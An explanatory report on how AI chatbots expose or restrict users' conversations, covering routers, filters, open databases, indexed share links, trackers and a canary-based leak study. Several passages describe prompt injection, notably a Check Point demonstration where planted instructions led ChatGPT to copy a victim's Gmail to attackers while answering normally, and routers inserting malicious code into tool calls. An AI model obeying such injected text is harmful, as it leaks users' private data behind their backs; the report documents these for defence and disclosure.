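# AI Chatbots on Communications Platforms: Data Leaks, Manipulated Disclosure and Censorship

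## How a chatbot handles a message, and what can go wrong

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. Some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, have their own websites and apps. Others are built into communications platforms, which are services such as WhatsApp, Teams, Slack, email and X that people use to exchange messages or posts. In both cases, the program that writes the answer usually runs on the computers of a provider, the company that runs the model or the chatbot service and receives the user's text. The question and the answer each pass through several pieces of software, which may belong to different companies. Some of those companies can read or keep the text, and some can block or change the answer.

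### The Lithuanian assessment

Lithuania's intelligence services discussed the two problems together in March 2026. The State Security Department (VSD) and its military counterpart, AOTD, devoted a page of their *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) to DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese chatbots that compete with ChatGPT. VSD also publishes the passage separately as *The use of Chinese artificial intelligence chatbots presents challenges*.

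According to VSD, both chatbots avoid discussing Taiwanese independence and the Tiananmen Square protests, while DeepSeek repeats Chinese politicians' statements and uses "we" in answers about China's position. VSD cites an exchange that Politico published in February 2025. Asked why China had blocked imports from Lithuania, DeepSeek expressed the hope that Lithuania would correct its mistakes, similar to what a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said in 2023. VSD says DeepSeek collects queries and uploaded documents, device details and IP addresses, and information from linked accounts such as Google's. It adds that more than a million pieces of data, including chat transcripts, leaked soon after the launch.

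The rest is inference. VSD takes the "we" as a sign that DeepSeek identifies with China, and concludes that such answers "suggest" bias. It also judges that Chinese AI software "possibly" lacks adequate security, which means a probability of 30 to 45% on the assessment's scale. The assessment cites no law for its statement that Chinese law entitles the government to data held by technology companies. The services also do not report how many questions they asked, in which language or of which version, so their account is good evidence that the chatbots have given such answers but poor evidence of how often. DW, the German broadcaster, tested DeepSeek in Chinese and English and likewise found evasions and state-approved narratives.

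Concerns about chatbots and sensitive data predate DeepSeek and extend to chatbots made outside China. Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion piece from 2023, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that chatbot developers could store sensitive queries, which others might then abuse, hack or leak. Digital Policy Alert's *State Data Protection Inspectorate opened an investigation into the DeepSeek app* records that Lithuania's data protection inspectorate advised against sharing sensitive information with DeepSeek in February 2025. That same month, India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid AI tools for official work, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

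Security engineers would sort these complaints using the terms confidentiality and integrity, which *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines for encrypted messaging. Confidentiality means that only the sender and the intended recipients can learn anything about a message's content. Integrity means that nobody can alter a message in transit without detection. The leak of DeepSeek's transcripts broke confidentiality, and an intermediary who secretly edits an answer breaks integrity. But an evasive answer about Tiananmen may break neither. If the provider built the chatbot to answer that way, the user receives exactly what the provider sent.

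### The path of one message

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed the prompt "pregnancy test near me" into the websites of 20 popular chatbots and recorded where information about each session went.

**The app.** The user's app or browser is the first to hold the message, in readable form. Any other code running on the same page can read it too, and chatbot websites commonly load code from analytics and advertising companies. Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one outside company, in many cases the conversation's web address or ID number rather than its words. The app's maker also controls where the message goes next and can add text to it.

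**The router.** Some apps send messages through a router, an intermediary that passes each prompt to one of several model providers. Ordinary web encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection. The app's connection ends at the router, which opens another to pass the message on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entire exchange therefore exists inside the router as plain text, including any passwords or access keys. The router's operator can read all of it, add instructions, substitute a cheaper model or edit the answer. The app cannot distinguish the provider's exact reply from a replacement.

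It is harder to establish how often operators do any of this. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 such services against the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. At nine of them, the accuracy of the answers differed from the official reference for at least one model. This does not prove that operators swapped the model, since changed settings or stored answers could have the same effect. The results also varied between rounds, with seven of 35 service-and-model pairs showing a difference in one round but not the other. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official service counted for identical requests. The operators may have been adding hidden text, or only counting differently. The researchers confirmed no planted content in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and setup requests, but an operator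 who tampers only under chosen conditions could pass such a test.

**The provider's servers and the input filter.** The provider's software decrypts the message, and from then on the provider can read it, whatever its policy on who may look. Many providers then run the prompt through an input filter, usually a smaller model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter in its Azure OpenAI service for developers. Separate classifiers grade each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. If a prompt is above the set level, the user gets an error message and the main model never processes the prompt. Whoever sets the categories and levels can therefore block an answer without changing the model.

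A language model is a program that continues text. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Board, describes the steps. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a likely next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The scores depend on billions of numerical settings, called parameters. The developer set these earlier by training the model on a vast body of text, then adjusting it towards answers that people or scoring programs rated higher.

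Training is thus the earliest point at which anyone can shape an answer, and it may explain the Lithuanian "we". The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports the same pronoun but explains it differently, as wording copied from official Chinese statements. A model trained on many foreign ministry transcripts could produce "we" because that word usually comes next in them. A developer could also have trained the model to say it on purpose, and the pronoun alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

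**The context.** The user's four words are only a small part of the context, which is everything the model can read while it writes an answer. The context normally opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user usually doesn't see. The conversation so far comes next, along with "memories", which Jazlan and colleagues describe as facts that the user asked the chatbot to keep or that the provider's software inferred from past chats. An operator can change every answer a chatbot gives by changing a line of the system prompt, without retraining the model.

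Retrieval adds still more text to the context. Software searches a collection of emails, files or web pages for passages related to the question and copies them in, so the model can answer from material that was never in its training data. However, the model may treat a sentence in a retrieved web page or email as an instruction, which engineers call indirect prompt injection. Anyone who can get text into the material being searched can attempt it.

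**Tools.** A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a calendar or a program that sends email. The model only produces text, so it cannot run a tool itself. The application describes the available tools in the context, and the model may then write a tool call, which is a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and the input to give it. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If a user asks where to find a pregnancy test nearby, the model would likely call a search tool, and the company that runs the search receives the query and supplies results that shape the answer. When a chatbot uses tools, errors and tampering can also affect more than the text on the screen. Xie and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant on a programmer's own machine, where an altered command runs with all of the programmer's permissions.

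**The output filter.** The chatbot's answer may also be checked. In Azure's system, the same classifiers grade both prompts and answers. If the application waits for the complete answer, a filtered one normally comes back empty. If it displays the answer as the model writes it, the text stops where the filter finds a violation, but the user has already seen the beginning. When the filter fails or times out, Microsoft lets the answer through unchecked, with an error code that the application's developer has to look for. Other operators could instead block all answers during a fault, which would protect against harmful text but also block harmless answers.

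**The screen.** Once the answer appears, the page contains both the prompt and the reply, and any outside code in the page can copy them. Three of the sites that Jazlan and colleagues tested (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the exact prompt and readable parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what visitors see and do for the site's owner. Genspark also sent the full prompt to Google to load a map beside its answer. The researchers used only one prompt in one browser, so other prompts or features could send more.

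**The log.** Finally, the provider's software usually stores the exchange. Knodel and colleagues list the uses of these records: showing users their past conversations, personalising the service, studying how people use it and training later models. The provider's staff may be able to read a log, as may people outside the company after a legal demand or a break-in. Logs can also influence later answers, since a memory drawn from an old chat may enter the context of a new one months later.

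### Three settings

The path a message takes depends on where the chatbot sits. With a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user is writing to the provider, which receives whatever the user types or uploads. The user has no reason to think the provider cannot read this material.

An assistant inside an encrypted messenger is confusing because the platform promises that it cannot read users' messages. In end-to-end encryption, only the communicating endpoints, normally the users' devices, hold the keys. WhatsApp carries a message between two friends as ciphertext, scrambled text that its own servers cannot decrypt. A language model cannot usefully process ciphertext, and the large models behind commercial assistants need far more computing power than a phone has. So when a user messages the assistant, the user's device sends a copy of the request to the provider's servers, encrypted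 in transit but readable by the provider on arrival.

End-to-end encryption does not prevent a recipient, or the recipient's app, from sharing a message after it arrives. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a friend showing your letter to somebody else, which private post cannot prevent. They also point out that a friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set an app to pass messages on automatically.

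WhatsApp tells its users that personal messages remain end-to-end encrypted, but that Meta, its owner, receives whatever people send to the Meta AI assistant, whether in a direct chat or in a group, where any member can start such an exchange. Many businesses store customers' messages with Meta, and some use AI to answer them, so WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted either. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) calls the readable path to Meta AI an "architectural anomaly" in an otherwise encrypted service. Meta's remedy is Private Processing, which its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) presents as a sealed server environment that the company cannot look into. Since May 2026, Meta has been extending it from message summaries to a special mode for chats with the assistant.

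A workplace assistant differs mainly in how much information it can retrieve. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a project, the software first searches the emails, chats and documents that the employee has permission to open, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding, and its *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* also lists meetings, contacts and the web as sources. The model then writes an answer, which Microsoft says goes through further security, privacy and compliance checks before the employee sees it. The exchange stays in the chat history until the employee deletes it.

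The main safeguard here is permission. According to Microsoft's description of the system, Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user is allowed to open. This limits exposure, but only as well as the organisation sets its permissions. If somebody has shared a salary file with the whole company, every employee's assistant can draw on it. Permissions also don't restrict who wrote the content. An employee has permission to open a stranger's email in their own mailbox, so its text can enter the context next to confidential files.

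### Moderation, content restriction and censorship

"Content restriction" is the neutral term for any rule, filter or trained habit that limits what a user gets to read, such as by blocking a prompt, cutting off an answer or evading a question. The most visible form is a refusal, an answer that declines the request. It may come from the model or from a filter that replaces the model's answer with its own text. Users are less likely to notice when an answer leaves something out.

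Moderation means checking content against a service's rules and acting on violations. Azure's four categories are a typical example. On consumer chatbots, moderation can also involve human reviewers and, in serious cases, referral to the police. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* stresses that these steps require text the provider can read. A provider that cuts off its own access to users' conversations therefore has to leave moderation to the model and to automatic filters inside the sealed environment.

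Censorship is the suppression of legitimate expression or information, and people nearly always disagree over what counts as "legitimate". Many would call a chatbot's silence about Tiananmen censorship, but few would say the same of a filter that blocks encouragement to self-harm. In cases between these, the two sides can describe the same restriction in opposite terms. DeepSeek's answers about its own limits cite safety, neutrality and minimising harm, while the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says that with such broad aims "virtually any field can be censored". Neither description is decisive, because the chatbot's account of itself is generated text like any other answer, and the service has a professional interest in Chinese influence. An outsider can directly establish which question, in which language, produced which refusal or omission. Calling that restriction censorship also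 requires judging that the user had a fair claim to the missing information.

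## Conversations exposed by storage faults and share links

A stranger can read a stored conversation if the company has set up its server badly or if the user has created a public link to the conversation. Neither requires tricking the model or breaking encryption.

### Open databases

Companies that run chatbots commonly rent storage from a cloud service, which checks each request for data against access rules that the company sets. If the rules require no password, or treat every visitor as a signed-in user, anyone who sends a request to the storage's internet address can get the data. The chatbot still works as usual, so the company may not notice.

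DeepSeek exposed the transcripts mentioned by Lithuania's intelligence services by leaving a database online without a password. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, listed about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone could reach. Web servers normally receive traffic through two standard ports, which are numbered channels for connections. Wiz found two more that led to the database. The researchers could type commands into it from an ordinary browser, and one short command listed its tables. One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including chat messages and secret access keys in plain text.

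One chat can produce many log entries, and some of the data concerned only the workings of DeepSeek's software, so log entries can't be counted as conversations. Wiz lists what the database contained but gives no number of users. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't mention any sign that others had found it first, although anyone who had could have taken full control of the database and possibly copied passwords and files from the server. VSD calls the incident a leak, but Wiz's evidence shows only that outsiders could have taken the data.

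Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users, exposed far more. It is a "wrapper", an app that passes messages to other companies' models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its own developer, Codeway, stored the chats in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* revealed in early 2026 that a security researcher who goes by Harry had gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. According to 404 Media, Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this app such users could open the stored chats. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes a simpler mistake, common on Firebase, in which the developer leaves the access rules public.

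The files contained each user's complete chat history, along with the times, the chosen model and the name the user had given the chatbot. Some people had asked the app to write suicide notes. Harry extracted a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages to analyse. The sample averages about 17 messages per user, compared with 12 in his totals, so the totals are plausible, but they still rest on his account. Codeway reportedly fixed the fault in all its apps within hours of hearing about it. It did not respond to Fox News's request for comment. Neither Fox News nor Malwarebytes reports that anyone other than Harry copied the messages.

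Harry also wrote a program that scans apps for the same mistake, and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he checked. Malwarebytes doesn't explain how he picked the 200, so the rate among all apps could be quite different. But the scan shows that an attacker could look for open databases automatically.

Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, a router run by a Hong Kong company, left a storage container on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public. Cybernews discovered the container on 2 August 2026. It held 17.6 million files, totalling nearly 23 terabytes. Images, video and audio made up almost all of the volume, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts and replies, and 26,000 compressed archives of conversation data. Some logs included birth dates and home addresses. Others came from the customer-support chatbot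 of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews notified 302.ai on 11 August and found the container closed on 8 September, so the files may have stayed open for up to four weeks after the warning. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals downloaded them, but it would be unlikely to have any, because a download is recorded only in the owner's access logs, if the owner keeps them.

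### How a share link becomes a search result

Users also publish conversations themselves, often without realising it. When a Claude user creates a public link, Anthropic, Claude's developer, copies the chat as it stands to a new web page. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* explains that anyone with the link can open this page without an account. The address includes a long random string that nobody could guess, so the page stays private only as long as everyone who has the address keeps it secret.

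Search engines find pages with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages and follow the links on them. According to Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*, a search engine normally finds a new address when the site's owner submits it, often in a list called a sitemap, or when a page it has already found links to it. A link in a single public forum post can be enough.

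Anthropic relied on robots.txt, a public file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not fetch, to keep crawlers away from shared chats. Crawlers can ignore the file. The major search engines obey it, but they can list a page without fetching it. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns that Google may still show a blocked page's address in its results if another site links to the page. The result has no description, but anyone who clicks on it can read the whole page.

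A noindex directive tells search engines to leave a page out of their results. The site's owner puts it in the page's code or in the header, a block of technical information that the server sends with the page. A crawler has to fetch the page to read the directive, so if robots.txt forbids fetching it, the page can still appear in search results. An owner who wants to keep a page out of Google therefore has to let Google's crawler read it or protect it with a password.

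### ChatGPT, Grok and Claude

On 30 July 2025, Fast Company reported that thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google results. Within a week, *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher had downloaded almost 100,000 of them. They included discussions of confidential contracts and the alleged texts of non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI withdrew the option to make shared chats searchable and had the chats removed from search results, but this did not delete the researcher's copies.

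Forbes (2025) reported in August that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published hundreds of thousands of conversations with its chatbot Grok. The following month, Forbes reported the same problem at Anthropic. Google had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations before removing them, and Anthropic said it blocked search engines from crawling its site.

The block did not prevent a repeat. On a weekend in late July 2026, a Reddit user pointed out that a Google search restricted to Claude's share addresses returned a long list of conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic says your leaked Claude chats are working as intended* describes what reporters and Reddit users found, including a medical report on a named patient, the phone numbers of primary-school-aged children and the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. TechSpot reported 200 or more conversations. Google's results soon disappeared, but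 Bing was still showing about 612 when WIRED checked.

These totals are a poor guide to which company was most careless. The ChatGPT figure counts what one researcher managed to download, while the Bing figure is the search engine's own estimate. It is also impossible to say what proportion of each service's shared chats became searchable without knowing how many were shared.

Reporters disagreed about whether Anthropic had marked the Claude pages noindex. WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of the pages. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found a noindex directive in the header on 27 July, but robots.txt still blocked crawlers from fetching the pages. Both findings could be correct if WIRED checked only the pages' code, or if Anthropic added the header after WIRED took its sample. Search Engine Journal could not establish what the server had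 sent when Google first discovered the links. However, robots.txt had blocked crawlers since at least September 2025, so Google's crawler would not have read a noindex directive even if there was one.

The problem extended to artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude and can publish separately from the chat. According to Search Engine Journal, robots.txt did not cover their addresses. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that artifacts could still be found on Google on the Monday afternoon, after the conversations had disappeared from it. They included business plans and a document on how to run a clinical trial.

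### Who was responsible for the Claude links

In its defence, Anthropic said that users had made these conversations public. A spokesperson said that the company does not give search engines a list of shared chats, and that the links "are not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves." The company added that a link appears in search results only after someone posts it where a crawler can find it, and that links sent in private messages do not appear.

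In 2025, a user whom Forbes had identified from an indexed Claude chat about work told the publication that they had never posted the conversation online. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation, which may still be correct because someone who received the link could have posted it. But the user's account suggests that not everyone affected had chosen to make their chat public.

Critics answered that Anthropic had designed the feature badly. The Next Web says Google Docs has a very similar sharing feature, yet shared documents do not appear in Google searches. It accepts that a shared chat is technically public, but doubts that someone sharing a patient's file understands that they are publishing it to the open web. Google also put the responsibility on Anthropic, saying that website owners decide whether search engines may index their pages. Pixel Envy agrees that Anthropic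 should always have blocked indexing, though it notes that links to files in Apple's iCloud Drive also used to appear in search results, so AI companies are not the only ones to have made this mistake.

The critics have the better argument about the search results. Even if users had posted every link, a noindex directive that crawlers could read would have kept the pages out of Google with little effort. Forbes had also shown ten months earlier that the robots.txt block was not enough. Anthropic now states on its help page that every shared chat carries a noindex instruction.

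The help page is right, however, that this does not make a public link private. Anyone with the address can still open the page, and some crawlers ignore noindex. Anthropic does not offer public links on its Team and Enterprise plans, where people have to sign in to see a shared chat. Having no public links avoids the problem but makes sharing less convenient.

Users can switch off a share link in Claude's privacy settings. The link stops working immediately, but the search result may take longer to disappear, and any copies other people have made remain. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) found that many of the exposed chats were still online after Google had stopped listing them, because their owners had not switched off the links. Artifacts have to be unshared separately, so a user who stops sharing a chat may leave a document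 from it online.

### Failures of separation between accounts

A chatbot service handles many people's data on shared machines, so its software has to keep each account's data separate. Security Affairs reports that in March 2023 the security researcher Gal Nagli found a way around this separation in ChatGPT. The flaw involved a cache, a server that stores copies of files to deliver them faster. A cache should keep only material that is the same for everyone, such as the style sheets that control a website's appearance.

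ChatGPT had a URL that returned the logged-in user's name, email address and access token, a code that proves the user's identity to the server. An attacker could add a made-up style sheet name to this URL and send the link to a victim. When the victim opened it, the cache treated the reply as a style sheet and stored it. The attacker could then open the same link, get the victim's token and take over the account.

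In September 2026, the security research group Check Point Research disclosed a flaw involving ChatGPT's ability to run programs. ChatGPT runs them in containers, isolated environments that cannot contact each other directly. But containers belonging to different accounts all fetched software from the same internal store and could attach notes to the items in it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could read notes written by another account's container.

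The researchers used these notes to pass information in both directions. They left instructions in the store, then gave the victim's ChatGPT a prompt that told it to look there. A shared conversation could have served the same purpose. ChatGPT followed the instructions, retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the researchers to collect, while answering the victim's question normally. The attack also depended on prompt injection, but it could not have used this route if OpenAI had kept the notes separate. OpenAI has since closed the route. TechRadar describes the researchers' demonstration but no thefts from real users.

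Another user's data may also appear without any attack. In *URGENT*, a case report on the vulnerability-reporting platform Bugcrowd, a researcher describes receiving a stranger's files and session data, including health information, during ordinary use of ChatGPT. According to the report, the vendor confirmed that the data was genuine. This would be more worrying than the Check Point flaw, because the victim could not have avoided it by ignoring a suspicious prompt. But the report is one researcher's account of a single case, and its title attributes the leak to prompt injection although the researcher describes harmless use.

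### Trackers that receive titles and links

Jazlan and colleagues found that many chatbot websites send conversation URLs to outside companies. How much this reveals depends on who can open the page.

In 2026, anyone with the address could read a Grok conversation by a user who had not logged in. Grok's website sent the conversation's address and title to Google Analytics, which measures how people use websites, regardless of the user's cookie choices. If a Grok user had accepted optional cookies and shared a conversation, TikTok's tracker also received words from the messages, because Grok put them in the description of a preview image. Perplexity, an AI search service, sent the addresses of conversations to Meta, and anyone with the link could read conversations by its logged-out users. Perplexity stopped sending the addresses to Meta on 3 April 2026, three days after a class action was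 filed in the United States.

ChatGPT and Claude let only the owner open an unshared conversation, so outside companies could not read it by visiting its URL. However, ChatGPT sent the titles of free users' conversations to Google Analytics, and a title alone can reveal an illness or a legal problem. Claude sent conversation URLs, along with the user's email address, to the provider of its customer-support window, even when the user never opened that window.

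Blocking trackers in the browser prevents only some of this. Anthropic had also configured its own servers to forward information about Claude users' activity to eleven advertising and analytics services, and a browser cannot block traffic between two companies' servers. Refusing optional cookies did stop the forwarding. There is no evidence that any of these outside companies read the conversations, but as with open databases, proof would probably have to come from access logs that outsiders cannot see.

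### What users hand over

People can also disclose confidential material simply by entering it into a chatbot. Samsung banned internal use of ChatGPT in 2023 after employees entered sensitive code. Entering the code took it out of Samsung's control without requiring a public link or a breach at OpenAI.

A similar case involved the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the US government's civilian networks. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* relays Politico's account that the Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part, blocked ChatGPT for its staff, but that Gottumukkala requested special access soon after he arrived in May and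 the agency made an exception for him. The uploads set off several security alerts and led to an internal review.

Politico got its information from four department officials, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT and called the arrangement "short-term and limited", but this does not establish what he uploaded. Senator Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to request copies of the documents and ask whether the reports were accurate and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. None of these accounts suggests that anyone outside OpenAI read them, but the department had lost direct control over the files and would have had to rely on OpenAI to delete them.

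## Conversations exposed on the way to the model

A prompt can also leak before it reaches the model. Many apps send prompts through several companies, and each of them can read and copy the text. Even someone who sees only the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can sometimes work out the topic of the conversation.

### Why several companies handle one prompt

A developer who uses models from several providers normally has to manage a separate account, access key and bill for each. *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* (Chen, Kankani and Malden) describes a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that replaces these with one address and one bill for more than 350 models. The app sends its prompts to Cloudflare, which passes them on to the model provider.

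When a chatbot uses an open-weight model, its conversations can pass through another company. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Many of these models are Chinese, but American software firms often have to keep their customers' data in the United States. PromptArmor's *identifying international model use in third party vendors* explains that these firms use hosting companies, which run other developers' models in American data centres.

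A router such as OpenRouter connects apps to many hosting companies. Some marketplaces send each request to the cheapest seller, which may be a reseller that forwards the prompt again. Each company that forwards the prompt decrypts it first.

Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 "transfer stations", servers that resell access to American models to users in China despite the providers' regional bans. The operator of a transfer station pools accounts with the provider and gives customers its own keys. The provider sees only the transfer station, not who the users are, but the operator can read everything they write. Most of the servers run one of two programs by the same developer, and the newer program has a feature for auditing prompts. Users in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes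 to one group of 304 servers in eight days. Team Cymru could measure this traffic but could not see the prompts, so its figures do not show how many operators keep or examine them.

China's Ministry of State Security has warned about the same business, saying that some operators keep users' data without permission and sell it to model developers for training, according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*. The article names no offending platform, and the ministry has its own reasons to discourage people from sending data abroad.

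VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a study of other routers. Seventeen free routers used cloud access keys that the researchers had planted in their own requests. Nine routers, one of them a paid service, added malicious code to the tool calls they returned. Some routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed them.

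### How the Dragos experiment worked

HD Moore led a much larger test between July and November 2026. Moore created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security, and is now chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. His team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services and published the results on 19 November.

The prompts looked like normal requests but contained canaries, unique fake secrets whose use reveals a leak. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* lists a web address, a login and an access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, among the canaries. The key worked, but the account behind it was empty. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that Dragos planted links to private collections of code.

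Dragos sent each canary in only one request, to one provider. Nobody could have guessed the secret or found it elsewhere. If someone opened the address or tried the key, Dragos could look up the request that had contained it, along with the model and the route. Any such use showed that someone had obtained the secret from that prompt, but any company along the route could have been responsible.

To locate the leak, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If someone used the canaries only after requests through one reseller, the leak was probably at that reseller or at a company further down the chain. The researchers also mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages, which can name these companies, and image downloads. A server that downloads an image mentioned in a prompt reveals its internet address. Hundreds of the routes included a system the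 researchers could not identify.

Press reports differ on how much of the experiment went through OpenRouter. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* says all the prompts did. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, which carries a Reuters report, says only that Dragos sent them to AI providers. If ENTER.CO is right, the results describe the companies available through one router and may not apply to other companies.

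### Break-ins at hosting companies

Dragos found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting companies. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some of them within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

According to UA.News, the thieves used the requests to search the test accounts for stored files and passwords and to try to switch on AI models, which they could then have run at the account holder's expense. They also set up their own user accounts so they could return. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that by November they were using ARTEX, an AI-driven program that finds and exploits security weaknesses.

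The hosting companies had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran. Moore infers from this that the attackers copied prompts as they entered the companies' systems. If so, a promise of zero data retention would not have prevented the theft, because it only commits a provider not to store prompts or answers after processing them.

Dragos concludes that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the companies processed them alongside the planted ones. The inference is strong because Dragos had made its prompts look normal, and a thief would have had little reason to copy only those. All three companies learned of the breaches from Dragos.

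OpenRouter responded by removing three hosting companies from its service. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three, although Together AI, Phala and Novita had all published disclosures. ENTER.CO summarises what each company admitted:

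| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and took credentials from its virtual machines | Requests to a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
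| Novita | A routing error sent requests to the model's developer, MiniMax | Some MiniMax requests from 28 May to 11 November |

Only Together AI and Phala describe an intruder, so these companies may not be the same three that Dragos found compromised. Together AI's case also shows the risk of storing samples. Its loss resembles the leaks from open databases at DeepSeek and Chat & Ask AI, except that many of the people who wrote the prompts would not have known that Together AI had them.

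### Resellers that kept prompts

Dragos also found resellers on an AI marketplace who could read and keep customers' prompts. The ordinary logging functions of their software recorded the text, so the resellers did not have to break into anything.

Moore concluded from comparing the routes that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who later used the planted credentials. There is good evidence that prompts leaked on these routes, but weaker evidence that resellers shared them deliberately, since an outsider might have stolen a reseller's logs. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* is more cautious and says resellers "may have retained" requests.

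The customer may have no agreement with the reseller. A developer chooses a router and a model, and the router or marketplace chooses who handles the request. People using the developer's app know even less about the route their requests take.

### Links opened despite zero-retention flags

Many routers let a developer attach a flag to a request, such as "no data collection" or "zero data retention". In Moore's words, the flag "only binds the first hop". The first company to receive the request may obey it, but the next may not have promised to do so.

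MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, provided the clearest example. Computers on its systems opened secret links from more than half of the requests that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests with a privacy flag and apparently lower for those without one. Flagged requests may have travelled by different routes, more of which led to MiniMax, so the difference does not show that the flags attracted attention.

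The links were typically opened from an internet connection in Singapore, two to three days after Dragos sent them. Whatever opened them that late must have stored at least the addresses, which a security program that checks links immediately does not need to do.

Moore also found that the pattern appeared only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud. The links were not opened when other companies ran the same models on their own servers. The leak therefore came from MiniMax's computers rather than its models' parameters, which matters to anyone deciding whether a Chinese open-weight model is safe to use.

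MiniMax said its security system had collected links from messages sent through other providers and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence in the requests it examined that anyone had disclosed conversations to third parties. Atlas Cloud, an American company that had forwarded requests to MiniMax, said this explanation matched its own findings.

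An automatic scanner would explain the regular delay and the single location, but not why one secret link appeared in a chat channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace messaging platform, 24 days after Dragos sent it. According to Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access*, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. This looks like people clicking on a link that a colleague had posted. They may have been investigating a suspicious address, but part of a customer's prompt had still reached people who should never have seen it.

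Someone also tried to download private code that the prompts had mentioned. Dragos noticed these attempts after the mass opening of links appeared to stop on 22 October. The Standard reports that nobody has established who made them or whether they succeeded, and that MiniMax's statement did not address the attempts or the Feishu chat. The researchers also saw unusual activity from the Moscow region, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened the links.

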